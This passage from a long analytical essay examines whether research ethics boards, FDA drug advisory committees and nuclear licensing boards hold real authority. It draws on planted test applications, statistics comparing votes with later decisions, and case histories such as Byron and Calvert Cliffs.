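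These drawbacks don't make the test unjustified, since the alternative was to learn how Coast reviewed proposals after patients had been injured. GAO also limited the test by never making the gel or recruiting anyone, and it didn't apply for federal research money because a fake applicant might displace a real one. The head of the federal office that oversees research on people argued that the scientists who vet grant applications would almost certainly have caught the fake. Because GAO hadn't applied, it had no result to check his claim against.

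Gale and colleagues used much less deception. The Health Research Authority asked 88 committees in advance whether they would take part in a blind exercise at some point, and Gale's team chose 12 of the 27 that agreed. Committees that volunteer may be more confident in their work than the 61 that didn't. Coordinators at four of the 12 chosen committees recognised the duplicate application, and the authority had to ask them not to tell the members.

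Even a harmless test takes up reviewers' time. An English committee has up to 18 members and considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting, so one application can use 12 hours of members' time, not counting reading. Across 12 committees, that is up to 144 hours. The applicants also had to write to each committee that asked for a response, sending a median of 941 words and in one case more than 5,000.

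### Whether catching a flaw means being able to stop a project

GAO's test put very little pressure on the boards to approve its proposal. The applicant was an unknown company with a post office box and one small study, and a board that rejected it lost only one modest fee. Rejecting the gel is therefore better evidence that a board examined the proposal carefully than that it had real authority.

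A planted application from a powerful insider would be a better test of authority. In the headset example, the hospital's most prominent surgeon could submit a dangerous protocol and complain to the medical director when the board objected. The surgeon and the director would both have to know about the test, and the board would have to believe they really wanted the study. Few hospitals would agree to this.

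The trial of milk feeds was a better test of authority than GAO's, because the applicants pushed back. They had decided beforehand to accept minor changes but defend opt-out consent, and they argued for it in writing and at meetings. Two committees heard their arguments and still refused, and another refused without any correspondence. The committee members believed they were blocking a real trial sponsored by a major university. Their refusals are therefore better evidence of authority than the refusals in the shared exercises, though nobody with power over the committees tried to make them change their minds.

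A board can also reject a proposal without stopping it if the applicant can go to another board. Kutz believed that a real company could have ignored the rejections from Fox and Argus and relied on Coast's approval, although a device this risky would also have needed the FDA's permission. If every board caught a given flaw two thirds of the time, independently of the others, an applicant who tried three boards would have a 70 percent chance of getting at least one approval. Among the English committees, which gave nine approvals and three refusals, an applicant who could take a refused trial to a second committee at random would be refused both times only once in 22 attempts.

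GAO also tested the demand for easy reviewers by inventing an ethics board. It named a three-legged dog as the board's president and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent in a protocol, hoping to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. A research coordinator said the company had picked this board for its low price and quick turnaround. GAO told the company it couldn't take the work, and destroyed the documents.

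Planted applications are practical where a proposal is short, comes from a stranger and is easy to fake. GAO assembled its fake gel study from material on the internet. It would be far harder to invent years of clinical trial data for a drug advisory committee, or a utility with a reactor site for a nuclear licensing board.

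## Drug advisory committees: votes compared with the decisions that followed

Drug advisory committees are hard to test with fake applications, but they leave a record that ethics boards don't. A committee usually votes in public, and the FDA makes its own decision weeks or months later, which can differ from the vote. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of votes with the decisions that followed, but they can't tell from this record what the FDA would have done without the vote.

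### Two counts of agreement

C. Joseph Ross Daval and three colleagues collected the minutes of 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021, for *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. At 219 of the meetings, the committee voted on whether the agency should approve a new drug. It voted in favour at 149 (68 percent) and against at 66 (30 percent), and four votes were ties. A veto rate of 30 percent is far above that of most ethics boards, but the FDA chooses which drugs the committees review and tends to send them difficult cases.

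The team then compared 298 votes with what the FDA did by the end of November 2022, excluding ties, votes replaced by a later vote, and actions they couldn't classify. The FDA acted in line with 262 of the votes, or 88 percent. Among drugs seeking first approval, it approved 142 of the 147 with a favourable vote and did not approve 40 of the 60 with a negative one. Agreement was about as high for new uses of drugs already on the market (51 of 57) and for safety measures (23 of 26).

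An earlier study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found more disagreement. It covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, and the FDA went against the committee in 22 percent of them. In three quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues found the reverse for first approvals, where 20 of the 25 disagreements were drugs the FDA approved after a negative vote.

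That reversal comes largely from how long after the vote each team tracked the FDA's decisions. Zhang's team looked at what the FDA had done within a year, but companies often return with more data after a refusal. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports 62 cases in which the FDA was stricter than the committee. Of these, 48 concerned new products, 29 of which later won approval. Daval's team published results for both time limits, so the effect is easy to see.

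| Votes on first approvals, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable vote, not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Negative vote, approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Agreement overall | 86% | 88% |

The FDA looks stricter than its advisory committees after one year, by 22 cases to 8, but more lenient by November 2022, by 20 to 5. The overall agreement rate barely changes because late approvals turn some disagreements into agreements and some agreements into disagreements.

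Even at one year, disagreement on first approvals in the later study was only 14 percent, so the time limit can't explain why Zhang's team found more disagreement overall. Part of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Zhang's sample started two years earlier and, as MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) noted, included medical devices.

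Zhang's team also found that the FDA went against the committee at 13 of the 27 meetings about safety measures, in 12 cases because it hadn't adopted a measure within a year. Daval's team found three such disagreements in 26, but allowed more time. But safety votes are such a small part of Zhang's sample that excluding them lowers the disagreement rate only from 22 to 20 percent.

The teams also had to reduce meetings with several votes to a single yes or no. Daval's team counted such a meeting as favourable when any of the votes supported approval for some use. Zhang told Brennan that picking one question per meeting loses detail, such as members' doubts about their own votes. The published totals don't show how much of the difference comes from these choices and how much from the different years and products.

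### What the gap between a yes and a no measures

By November 2022 the FDA had approved 97 percent of new drugs after a favourable vote and 33 percent after a negative one. The difference of 64 percentage points would measure the effect of the vote only if the two groups of drugs had been equally good. Committee members and FDA reviewers read the same trial results, so a drug with a failed trial will tend to do badly with both.

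An FDA that never looked at the votes could produce almost the same gap. Suppose 400 drugs go to committees, 280 with strong evidence and 120 with weak evidence. The FDA approves every drug with strong evidence and a quarter of those with weak evidence. The committees vote for 95 percent of the drugs with strong evidence and 10 percent of those with weak evidence.

| Committee's vote | Strong drugs | Weak drugs | Approved by the FDA | Approval rate |
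|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 266 | 12 | 269 of 278 | 97% |
| No | 14 | 108 | 41 of 122 | 34% |

The gap here is 63 points, even though the votes changed nothing. Real FDA officials read the votes and probably sometimes follow them against their first inclination, but a gap of 64 points is about what one could expect even if the votes never changed a decision.

Daval and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the FDA chooses committee members to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compares the votes of permanent and temporary members at 88 meetings in those years. Temporary members made up half of the voters. If the FDA had used their seats to steer the result, they should have sided with it more often than permanent members did. Their recommendations matched the FDA's action 87.5 percent of the time, against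 80.7 percent for permanent members, a difference that could easily be chance. This is some evidence against heavy steering in those years, although the FDA appoints the permanent members too.

A simple count of approvals after negative votes can also hide a committee's influence, because it doesn't separate cases where the FDA waited for the evidence the committee wanted from cases where it didn't. If a committee votes no, the company runs another trial and the FDA approves the drug three years later, the approval counts as a disagreement in the November 2022 figures, though the committee may have got what it wanted. One committee voted to defer a decision on using the cancer drug pembrolizumab for an aggressive form of breast cancer until trial results came in. The FDA waited for the results and then approved that use. Committees also voted to delay the cancer drugs olaparib and selinexor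 until trials had finished, but the FDA approved both without waiting.

Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after a negative one. The longer wait is a heavy burden for a company, but the vote doesn't account for all of it, because a drug with weak data might have needed another trial anyway.

Six drugs, including the weight-loss drug lorcaserin, got a negative vote at one meeting and a favourable vote at a second, and the FDA then approved all six. Daval's study left these first votes out of its 60. With them included, the FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 drugs that committees had voted against, or 39 percent. It approved the other 20 of those 26 without asking the committee to vote again, so members had no chance to say whether any new evidence had answered their objections.

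Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from divided committees more often than from united ones. This may be because votes influence the agency, since a 12–1 vote is harder to ignore than a 7–6 vote. But members also tend to split when the evidence is ambiguous, and the FDA's reviewers would then be more likely to reach a different view regardless of the vote.

More direct evidence would come from cases in which FDA staff had taken a position before the meeting. The agency normally publishes its reviewers' assessment shortly beforehand. If the staff opposed a drug, the committee supported it and the FDA then approved it, the vote may well have changed the outcome.

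### The power to call a meeting

The biggest problem with agreement rates is that they cover only the drugs the FDA chose to send to a committee. The agency has used committees less and less. Only 114 of the 482 new drugs it approved from 2010 to 2021 had gone to a committee first (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). The yearly share was 55 percent in 2010, 59 percent in 2011, 8 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2021, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group citing the same research.

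Agreement between votes and decisions stayed fairly steady over this period, but that can happen even if the committees lose all their influence. An agency might face 40 hard decisions a year and send all of them to a committee. If the two initially disagree about ten drugs and the agency adopts the committee's view on five, they end up agreeing on 35 of 40, or 87.5 percent, and the committee has changed five outcomes. Some years later, the agency might send the committee only eight of its 40 hard decisions, leaving out most of those likely to cause trouble. If they disagree about one drug and the agency keeps to its own view, agreement is 7 out of 8, still 87.5 percent, but the committee has changed no outcomes.

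In the submission model, applicants kept weak projects from the reviewer because they feared a refusal, though this normally meant giving the projects up. With drug advisory committees, the agency decides what the committee reviews and can ignore its advice. The agency can also skip the committee and still approve the drug.

In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised that dose without calling the committee back. The committee didn't vote on the authorisation, so it can't be counted as a disagreement in a comparison of votes with decisions.

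The decline may have reasons other than avoiding unwelcome advice. Daval and colleagues suggest that meetings may have come to take too many resources to prepare, or that the agency may have come to rely more on its own reviews. They doubt that the pandemic explains much, since committees could meet online. Meetings without a vote on a regulatory question also fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021, although the FDA had no negative votes to avoid at those meetings.

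Selection can also lower the agreement rate. If the FDA consults a committee only when its own staff are divided, the agency and the committee should disagree more often than they would on a random set of drugs. The rate for all new drugs could therefore be higher or lower than 88 percent, a figure that leaves out the great majority of recent approvals.

### Two approvals after a negative vote

Eteplirsen was the first drug the FDA approved for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys boys' muscles because their bodies can't make the protein dystrophin. Sarepta's drug is meant to help the body produce a shortened version of the protein. The company's main evidence came from comparing 12 boys who took the drug with earlier patients who had not.

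In April 2016, after dozens of patients and relatives had pleaded for the drug, the committee voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that this comparison was not substantial evidence that the drug worked. It also voted 7–6 that the company had not shown enough dystrophin to make a benefit reasonably likely. The FDA's review team also opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled it. A senior reviewer, Ellis Unger, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock.

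In September 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a protein level, on the condition that it later confirms that patients benefit. In this case the protein was dystrophin, which had reached about 1 percent of the normal amount in the boys. The committee and the review staff agreed with each other, but one official's judgement prevailed over both. The committee's vote on the question that mattered for accelerated approval was as close as it could be. If one member had switched sides, the case would have been counted as an agreement.

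Aducanumab is a clearer case of the FDA overriding its advisory committee. Biogen designed the drug to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. A later analysis, with more data, found that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's clinical reviewers viewed the evidence favourably, but an agency statistician did not.

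The committee met in November 2020, and 10 of its 11 members voted against the drug, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The FDA approved it in June 2021, again through accelerated approval, because it reduced amyloid. The members had mainly considered whether the favourable trial showed that patients did better, and the FDA hadn't asked them to vote on whether a reduction in amyloid could substitute for that evidence. The agency could therefore argue that it had approved the drug on a different basis, but it hadn't gone back to the committee to consider that basis.

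Several members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard physician Aaron Kesselheim, said it "might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory. Kesselheim then helped write both studies of committee use that Daval led. His view of the decision may have influenced their recommendations, but the counts come from public records.

The FDA published a point-by-point reply to the committee's objections. Craven reports that it doesn't usually do this when it approves a drug after a negative vote. If the FDA had to publish such replies, overruling a committee would take more work and outsiders could check the reasons. That might give committees some influence without giving them any formal authority.

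The vote may also have mattered outside the FDA. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Insurers and hospitals had a public reason to hesitate because 10 of the 11 committee members had opposed the drug. But they could also read the trial results, so, as with the FDA's own decisions, it is hard to separate the influence of the vote from that of the evidence.

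The FDA approved eteplirsen about five months after its committee vote and aducanumab about seven months after. Many of the 20 approvals in the November 2022 count may have followed years of new trials, but these two did not. Cases like these show that the committee did not control the outcome. They don't show how often a negative vote stops a drug, because drugs stopped this way cause much less public argument. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved only eight of the 66 drugs that committees voted against.

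### The FDA's own refusals

The FDA sends a complete response letter when it refuses to approve a drug in its current form, so counting these letters measures the agency's decisions, not its committees' votes. The FDA says its drug centre sent 19 of them for 18 novel drugs in 2025. The centre approved 46 novel drugs that year, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*. If no drug was in both groups, the FDA refused 18 of 64, or 28 percent.

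Figures for whole groups of applications are similar. According to preliminary FDA data on applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year, 76 percent of those with priority review and 68 percent of those with standard review won approval in the first round, so 24 and 32 percent did not. The consultancy Avalere Health found that 37 percent of drugs and biologics received a complete response letter in the 2018–2022 cycle of the FDA's user-fee programme, according to RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*.

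An FDA official said that 85 percent of the novel drugs approved in 2025 were approved in the first round of review. That figure excludes drugs the agency refused and never approved, so the other 15 percent is not a refusal rate.

By any of these counts, the FDA refuses a much larger share of applications than most ethics boards do, but it could do that without any advisory committees. In 2025 committees voted on only seven drug applications, so most of the 18 novel drugs the agency refused can't have had a vote that year. The FDA's high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that its committees have authority. A lower rate wouldn't necessarily mean the committees were weaker, if the agency was following their favourable votes.

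Many of the refusals are also temporary. Companies can resubmit, and a drug can still reach the market even after two complete response letters. A count of letters therefore overstates the number of drugs the agency keeps out for good, although each letter may delay a drug by months or years.

### Bypassed and recalled, 2025–2026

Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines and cell therapies, cancelled a committee meeting planned for July 2025 on deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne. The agency refused to approve it that month. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, discussed hormone replacement therapy and antidepressants with panels of scientists he had picked himself, which were exempt from the disclosure and vetting rules for advisory committees. In 2022, before joining the agency, Makary called it "a slap in the face to science" to approve Covid boosters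 for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting the vaccine committee.

In September George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Tidmarsh argued that the meetings took a lot of work and were redundant now that the FDA published its complete response letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. Lurie's point is the important one for authority, because outsiders can't change a decision by reading the agency's explanation afterwards.

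The FDA had held seven advisory committee meetings of all kinds since January, compared with 22 in the same months of 2024. Tidmarsh later seemed to soften his position, and resigned in November over an unrelated matter. But the agency held no committee meeting on a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. At the July meeting, members voted 10–1 that the antipsychotic Rexulti had not been shown to work for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA refused to approve it for that use in September.

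The FDA also seemed to give less weight to the few votes held in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies, cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, found that the agency went against three of seven votes that year, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024. It approved Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes and refused SI-6603 after a favourable one. If the true rate were still 16 percent, three or more disagreements in seven votes would occur about 9 percent of the time. The result is suggestive, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2025 rate runs from about 10 to 82 percent. The fall in the number of meetings is much stronger evidence that the committees had lost influence.

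Advisory committee meetings resumed as the FDA's leadership changed. Prasad left at the end of April 2026 and Makary in May, and the new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said he wanted more meetings. Alvarado (2026) reported in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* that in June a committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year. However, at the first resumed meeting, cancer advisers voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant because they disagreed with the design of its trial, according to Reuters' *FDA panel rejects risk-benefit profile of AstraZeneca cancer drug* (2026).

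None of this required a change in the committees' formal powers. The FDA renewed the cancer committee until September 2028 (*Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal*, 2026), but a charter doesn't oblige anyone to call a meeting. The person who decides how much to use the committees may change again soon. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported another change in the agency's leadership in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

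Two votes held a day apart in July 2026 show how much the circumstances of a vote matter. The first was on deramiocel, which Capricor had resubmitted with a new trial. FDA reviewers objected that the company had changed its main measure and methods after the last patient's final visit. When they used the original analysis plan, the result was not statistically significant. According to *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026), committee members worried that the result depended on how the company had handled data from just a few patients. They voted 9–3 against deramiocel.

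*FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reported that the FDA refused deramiocel again in November, citing "serious data integrity violations". The reviewers and the committee had also opposed approval, so the case counts as an agreement but provides little evidence of whether the vote mattered. The agency had also refused the therapy in 2025 without a committee, though that decision was based on an earlier trial.

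The second vote was on RP1, a melanoma treatment made by Replimune. The FDA had refused it twice, and its staff still viewed it unfavourably before the meeting (AJMC, 2026). The committee voted 10–3 in favour. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the severity of the disease, the lack of other treatments and a larger confirmatory trial that was well under way. One week later the FDA granted accelerated approval, which its internal review committee now also recommended (Liang, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, 2026).

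RP1 is better evidence of real authority than dozens of ordinary agreements, because the agency reversed itself straight after the vote. But it isn't conclusive, because the officials in charge during the refusals had left, and their successors might have approved the drug anyway. A favourable vote would then have given them public support for a decision they already wanted.

A committee's membership also matters. Shortly before these two meetings, the committee had only four standing members, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*, and the FDA could wait until two days beforehand to name the rest. Twelve people voted on deramiocel and thirteen on RP1, so unless the FDA had just filled the permanent seats, at least two thirds of the voters were temporary members.

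A different committee met that month to consider peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for healing and weight loss. The FDA had restricted them three years earlier over safety concerns, but Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had since embraced them. Before the meeting, some FDA officials worried about newly appointed members' ties to peptide businesses, Al-Faruque noted. The members narrowly recommended allowing pharmacies to make four of the peptides for individual patients, although good evidence of safety and benefit was lacking (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If the FDA now lifts the restrictions, its decisions will count in later studies as four more cases in which the agency followed its advisers.

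## Nuclear licensing boards: case histories of rare denials

Nuclear licensing boards, unlike the FDA's committees, have refused so few applicants since they began work in 1962 that their refusal rate is not very informative. But each refusal left a long public record of testimony and rulings, so outsiders can find out what the board objected to, what the company did about it and whether the refusal changed anything.

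### How an application reaches a board

After the NRC accepts an application for review, it publishes a notice, and people whose interests the plant could affect have traditionally had 60 days to request a contested hearing. They must show standing, usually by living near the site, and submit at least one admissible contention. An admissible contention must dispute something specific that matters to the licensing decision and be supported by facts or expert opinion.

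If the board admits a contention, the company, the opponents and the NRC's staff exchange documents and submit testimony. The board then holds an evidentiary hearing and issues an initial decision. The company has the burden of proof, so the board should deny the application if the evidence leaves real doubt about an admitted contention. The NRC abolished its appeal boards in 1991, and appeals now go to the agency's five commissioners.

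Opponents can lose most of their case at the admission stage. Public Citizen's *Government Administrative Body Affirms Role of Citizens' Groups in Licensing Hearing* (2004) describes a ruling on Clinton, Illinois, where the power company Exelon wanted to reserve a site for a new reactor. Four groups petitioned, and the board admitted a contention about clean energy alternatives such as wind and solar. It rejected others about energy efficiency, a state moratorium on new reactors, nuclear waste, safety and security. The board later dismissed the remaining contention without an evidentiary hearing, and the NRC issued the permit in 2007.

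The commissioners can also take an issue away from the boards. In 1981 they barred boards from considering how an earthquake might complicate the emergency response to a reactor accident. According to a volume of NRC decisions from 1984, they reopened the question for the Diablo Canyon plant in California after their staff suggested that plants in earthquake zones might need such a review. A count of board decisions therefore includes cases in which the board had no power to refuse a licence over the opponents' main concern.

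The mandatory hearing takes place even if nobody objects. Congress required it for construction permits in 1957 because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. As NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains, the agency chose to use the hearing to check whether its staff's completed review was adequate. Members of the public could not take part, so to refuse a permit, the hearing officers would have had to reject the work of the agency's own experts without hearing from anyone opposed to the plant.

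A plant with a construction permit doesn't need another mandatory hearing to get its operating licence, so the board in the Byron case could refuse a licence only because opponents had asked for a hearing.

### Byron

Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago electricity company, was building two reactors at Byron, Illinois. Its contractors employed inspectors to check safety-related work such as welds and wiring. Fitzgerald's *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (1985), an NRC memo with the appeal board's final decision attached, traces the dispute to early 1982, when an NRC team visited the site. The team found no serious construction defects, but it found problems with how the contractors had tested and certified their inspectors. Unqualified inspectors might have missed defects that the team also missed.

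The company responded by having properly certified inspectors recheck what a sample of the original inspectors had each accepted in their first 90 days. An original inspector passed if the second inspector agreed with at least 95 percent of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and 90 percent on the visual quality of welds. If he failed, they checked his next 90 days. If he failed again, they checked all his remaining work of that kind and enlarged the sample of inspectors by half.

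By the end of 1983 the licensing board had only a preliminary report on this programme. On 13 January 1984 it refused the operating licence. The board had ruled for the company on seven of the eight disputed issues (NRC 1984), but found that the company had not met its burden of proof on quality assurance. The board was most concerned about the electrical contractor, Hatfield, and the piping contractor, Hunter, because the company was rechecking only a sample of their work. It said a reinspection programme might resolve its concerns, and it did not consider the company incapable of running a reliable quality programme.

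Commonwealth Edison appealed. In May the appeal board agreed that the licensing board was right not to authorise a licence while doubts remained about the inspectors. But it held that the licensing board should have waited for the final results, which had arrived in February. It sent the case back for another hearing and asked whether the company had repaired the defects it found or shown that they were harmless.

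That hearing ran from 23 July to 24 August. All the sampled inspectors from Hatfield, Hunter and a testing contractor had passed on objective matters, but five had failed on welds. Four had done no further inspections, so the company tested substitutes, who passed. The fifth, from the testing contractor, failed a second time. The company rechecked the rest of his accessible work and tested every colleague who had inspected accessible welds. All of these colleagues passed. Sargent & Lundy, which had designed the plant, evaluated the defects and found none that affected safety.

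The licensing board authorised the licence on 16 October 1984. Fifteen days later the NRC issued a licence to load fuel and operate at up to 5 percent of full power, according to the transcript of a later NRC meeting. The appeal board upheld the licensing board's decision in December, and the first reactor received its full-power licence in February 1985.

### Whether the Byron refusal mattered

The opponents, who included the Rockford League of Women Voters, disputed the evidence from the second hearing. *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal* (Cassel and Wright, 1984) argued that the programme had sampled inspections without regard to their importance for safety. A disproportionate number concerned paperwork, where an error was unlikely to be dangerous. A company witness had sorted the inspections into four levels of safety importance, but nobody had reanalysed the results by level.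 The contractors had also reinspected their own work, and the second inspector could see the first inspector's decision.

The licensing board replied that the programme was a test of the inspectors' competence and not a direct check on the plant. But it was a poor test of competence, because the company rechecked only work that the original inspectors had accepted. If 97 percent of a contractor's work was sound, an inspector who approved everything without looking would have agreed with a careful second inspector 97 percent of the time, and passed. The results are therefore stronger evidence of good workmanship than of competent inspection. They should still reassure people living near the plant, provided the sample included enough of the most important parts.

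The board also refused to hear some of the opponents' evidence. Three of the opponents' five proposed witnesses testified, and the board accepted only one witness's testimony in full. It excluded a reliability engineer with 25 years' experience, partly because his testimony came late. This makes the second decision less convincing than the first, because the company had an engineering firm to explain its results, while the opponents could present only part of their reply.

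The board's refusal made the company prove its claims, though the case can look like a sign of weakness because the company got its licence nine months later with the same contractors. The reinspection programme was already under way, so the refusal didn't cause it. Before the refusal, the company had offered a preliminary report that the NRC's staff could not vouch for. Afterwards it had to produce final results, explain what it had done about each kind of defect, and defend all this under cross-examination. Some of that would probably have happened anyway, because the staff also wanted the final results.

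In effect, the refusal was a deferral. If the board had waited another month or two for the final report, it might have reopened the hearing without refusing anything, and its record would show only a delay. Byron is still strong evidence against rubber-stamping, because the board refused an operating licence for a plant that had cost billions of dollars, and the appeal board did not simply overturn the decision when the company asked. The case is weaker evidence that the board could have stopped the plant for good, because the final results were favourable and nobody learned what would have happened if they had been bad.

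The opponents also deserve some of the credit. A League representative told a later hearing, according to an NRC transcript, that their lawyer had used limited resources to bring out deficiencies "that would not have been litigated otherwise." The League had an interest in saying so, and NRC inspectors had found the certification problem themselves. But without opponents, the operating licence would not have gone to a hearing before a board that could refuse it.

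### The other refusals

Calvert Cliffs 3 was a planned reactor in Maryland. The applicant, UniStar, began as a joint venture between an American power company and Électricité de France (EDF), which the French government mostly owned. EDF bought out its partner in 2010. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited foreign ownership or control of an American reactor, so in 2012 a licensing board found UniStar ineligible for a licence. The commissioners upheld the decision in 2013, and UniStar withdrew the application in 2015.

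This refusal stood, but it was based on UniStar's ownership, not the reactor's safety. The NRC's staff had already reached the same conclusion, so the board did not have to go against them. The project was also in financial trouble because the American partner had left after rejecting the terms of a federal loan guarantee. Congress has since relaxed the ownership restriction through the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which lets the NRC license reactors owned by companies from most wealthy democracies, including France, if it finds no threat to security or public safety.

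Utility Dive reported that Calvert Cliffs was the first commercial reactor for which the NRC had upheld a refusal, and that the only earlier refusal, later reversed, was for a plant in Louisiana. Apart from the location, that description fits Byron, which is in Illinois. In Louisiana, a board refused a licence for a uranium enrichment plant. The table includes that case, a case about a store for spent reactor fuel, and a refusal by the NRC's staff.

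| Project | Who refused | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron, Illinois, 1984 | Licensing board | Doubts about construction inspectors | Same board authorised the licence nine months later |
| Claiborne enrichment plant, Louisiana, 1997 | Licensing board | Inadequate study of possible racial bias in choosing the site and of harm to two Black communities | Commissioners partly reversed the decision; company withdrew in 1998 |
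| Private Fuel Storage, Utah, 2003 | Licensing board | Risk that a military jet would crash into the site | Board accepted a new analysis in 2005; nobody built the store |
| Calvert Cliffs 3, Maryland, 2012 | Licensing board | Foreign ownership | Commissioners upheld the refusal; company withdrew in 2015 |
| Oklo's Aurora reactor, Idaho, 2022 | NRC staff | Missing safety information | Company free to reapply |

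The list may be incomplete, since boards also handle smaller licences for research reactors and radioactive materials. In the Utah case, the board ruled that it could not approve the storage facility as proposed, and the company came back with an analysis of how likely a crash was to release radiation. As in the Byron case, the board refused on safety grounds and then accepted better evidence. No board in the table permanently blocked a power reactor because of a safety defect.

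Oklo, a California start-up, applied in 2020 to build and run a very small reactor. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff accepted the application for review but refused it in January 2022, saying that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and which parts of the plant were important for safety. No licensing board took part, so the case doesn't show whether the boards have real authority, though refusals like this one leave them with fewer weak applications to refuse.

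### What to divide by

Under the older system, a company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. Federal energy statistics count 177 construction permits for power reactors and 132 full-power operating licences issued by 2011. The 132 include Byron's two reactors, which were refused at first and licensed later. The boards' refusal rate for operating licences was therefore 1.5 percent of reactors counting first decisions, and zero counting only final ones. Many of these reactors never had a contested operating licence hearing, so the first-decision rate would be higher among contested cases.

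Most companies that planned new reactors after 2000 applied for a combined licence to build and operate. They filed 18 applications between 2007 and 2009, and Oklo filed another in 2020. The NRC granted eight and refused two, the Calvert Cliffs and Oklo applications. Companies withdrew or suspended the other nine.

| What counts as a veto | Applications | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a licensing board | 1 of 9 decided, leaving out Oklo | 11% |
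| Refusal by a board or the staff | 2 of 10 decided | 20% |
| Refusal, withdrawal or suspension | 11 of 19 filed | 58% |

The 20 percent figure comes from one ownership dispute and one incomplete application. The 58 percent figure is even less useful as a measure of scrutiny, because cheap natural gas and weak electricity demand ended many of the projects it counts. The eight successful applications covered 14 reactors, and companies have finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

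Contested hearings are too few to give a reliable refusal rate soon. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the NRC expects opponents to request hearings in about 15 proceedings a year. Boards would grant the request in about 60 percent of them, and about a third would reach an evidentiary hearing. If that means a third of the 15, boards would decide five such cases a year. At that pace, they would need about 60 years to reach the 299 decisions required to distinguish a refusal rate of zero from one of 1 percent.

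### Plants that disappeared without a refusal

In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a large reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, New York, across the river from Manhattan. Residents objected, and the AEC's staff had doubts about putting a reactor among so many people. The company withdrew in January 1964, saying it could buy hydroelectric power from Canada instead. Either the resistance to the site or the Canadian power could plausibly explain the withdrawal, so the case can't be confidently counted as a hidden refusal.

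Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco and close to the San Andreas Fault. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that also reviewed reactors, thought the company could build there safely. But in October 1964 the AEC's staff concluded that the site was unsuitable, and the company withdrew within days. The staff stopped the plant without any board having refused it.

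Regulators can also stop a plant late in construction without refusing a licence. In November 1982 the commissioners halted safety-related work at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of serious quality problems. In January 1984, a week after the Byron refusal, the owners decided to convert the nearly finished plant to burn coal. Zimmer never ran as a nuclear plant, but a table of refused licences would leave it out and include Byron, which went on to run for decades.

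American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them, mainly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and building costs and interest rates rose. Stricter rules added to the costs, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the cancellations can't be treated as vetoes by licensing boards.

Boards can also approve a plant with conditions. The low-power licence at Byron, for example, was a temporary restriction that let the company load fuel and test the reactor but required further permission to sell much electricity. As with the surveillance court's modifications, counting conditions would not show how much a board had changed a proposal.

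### Shoreham

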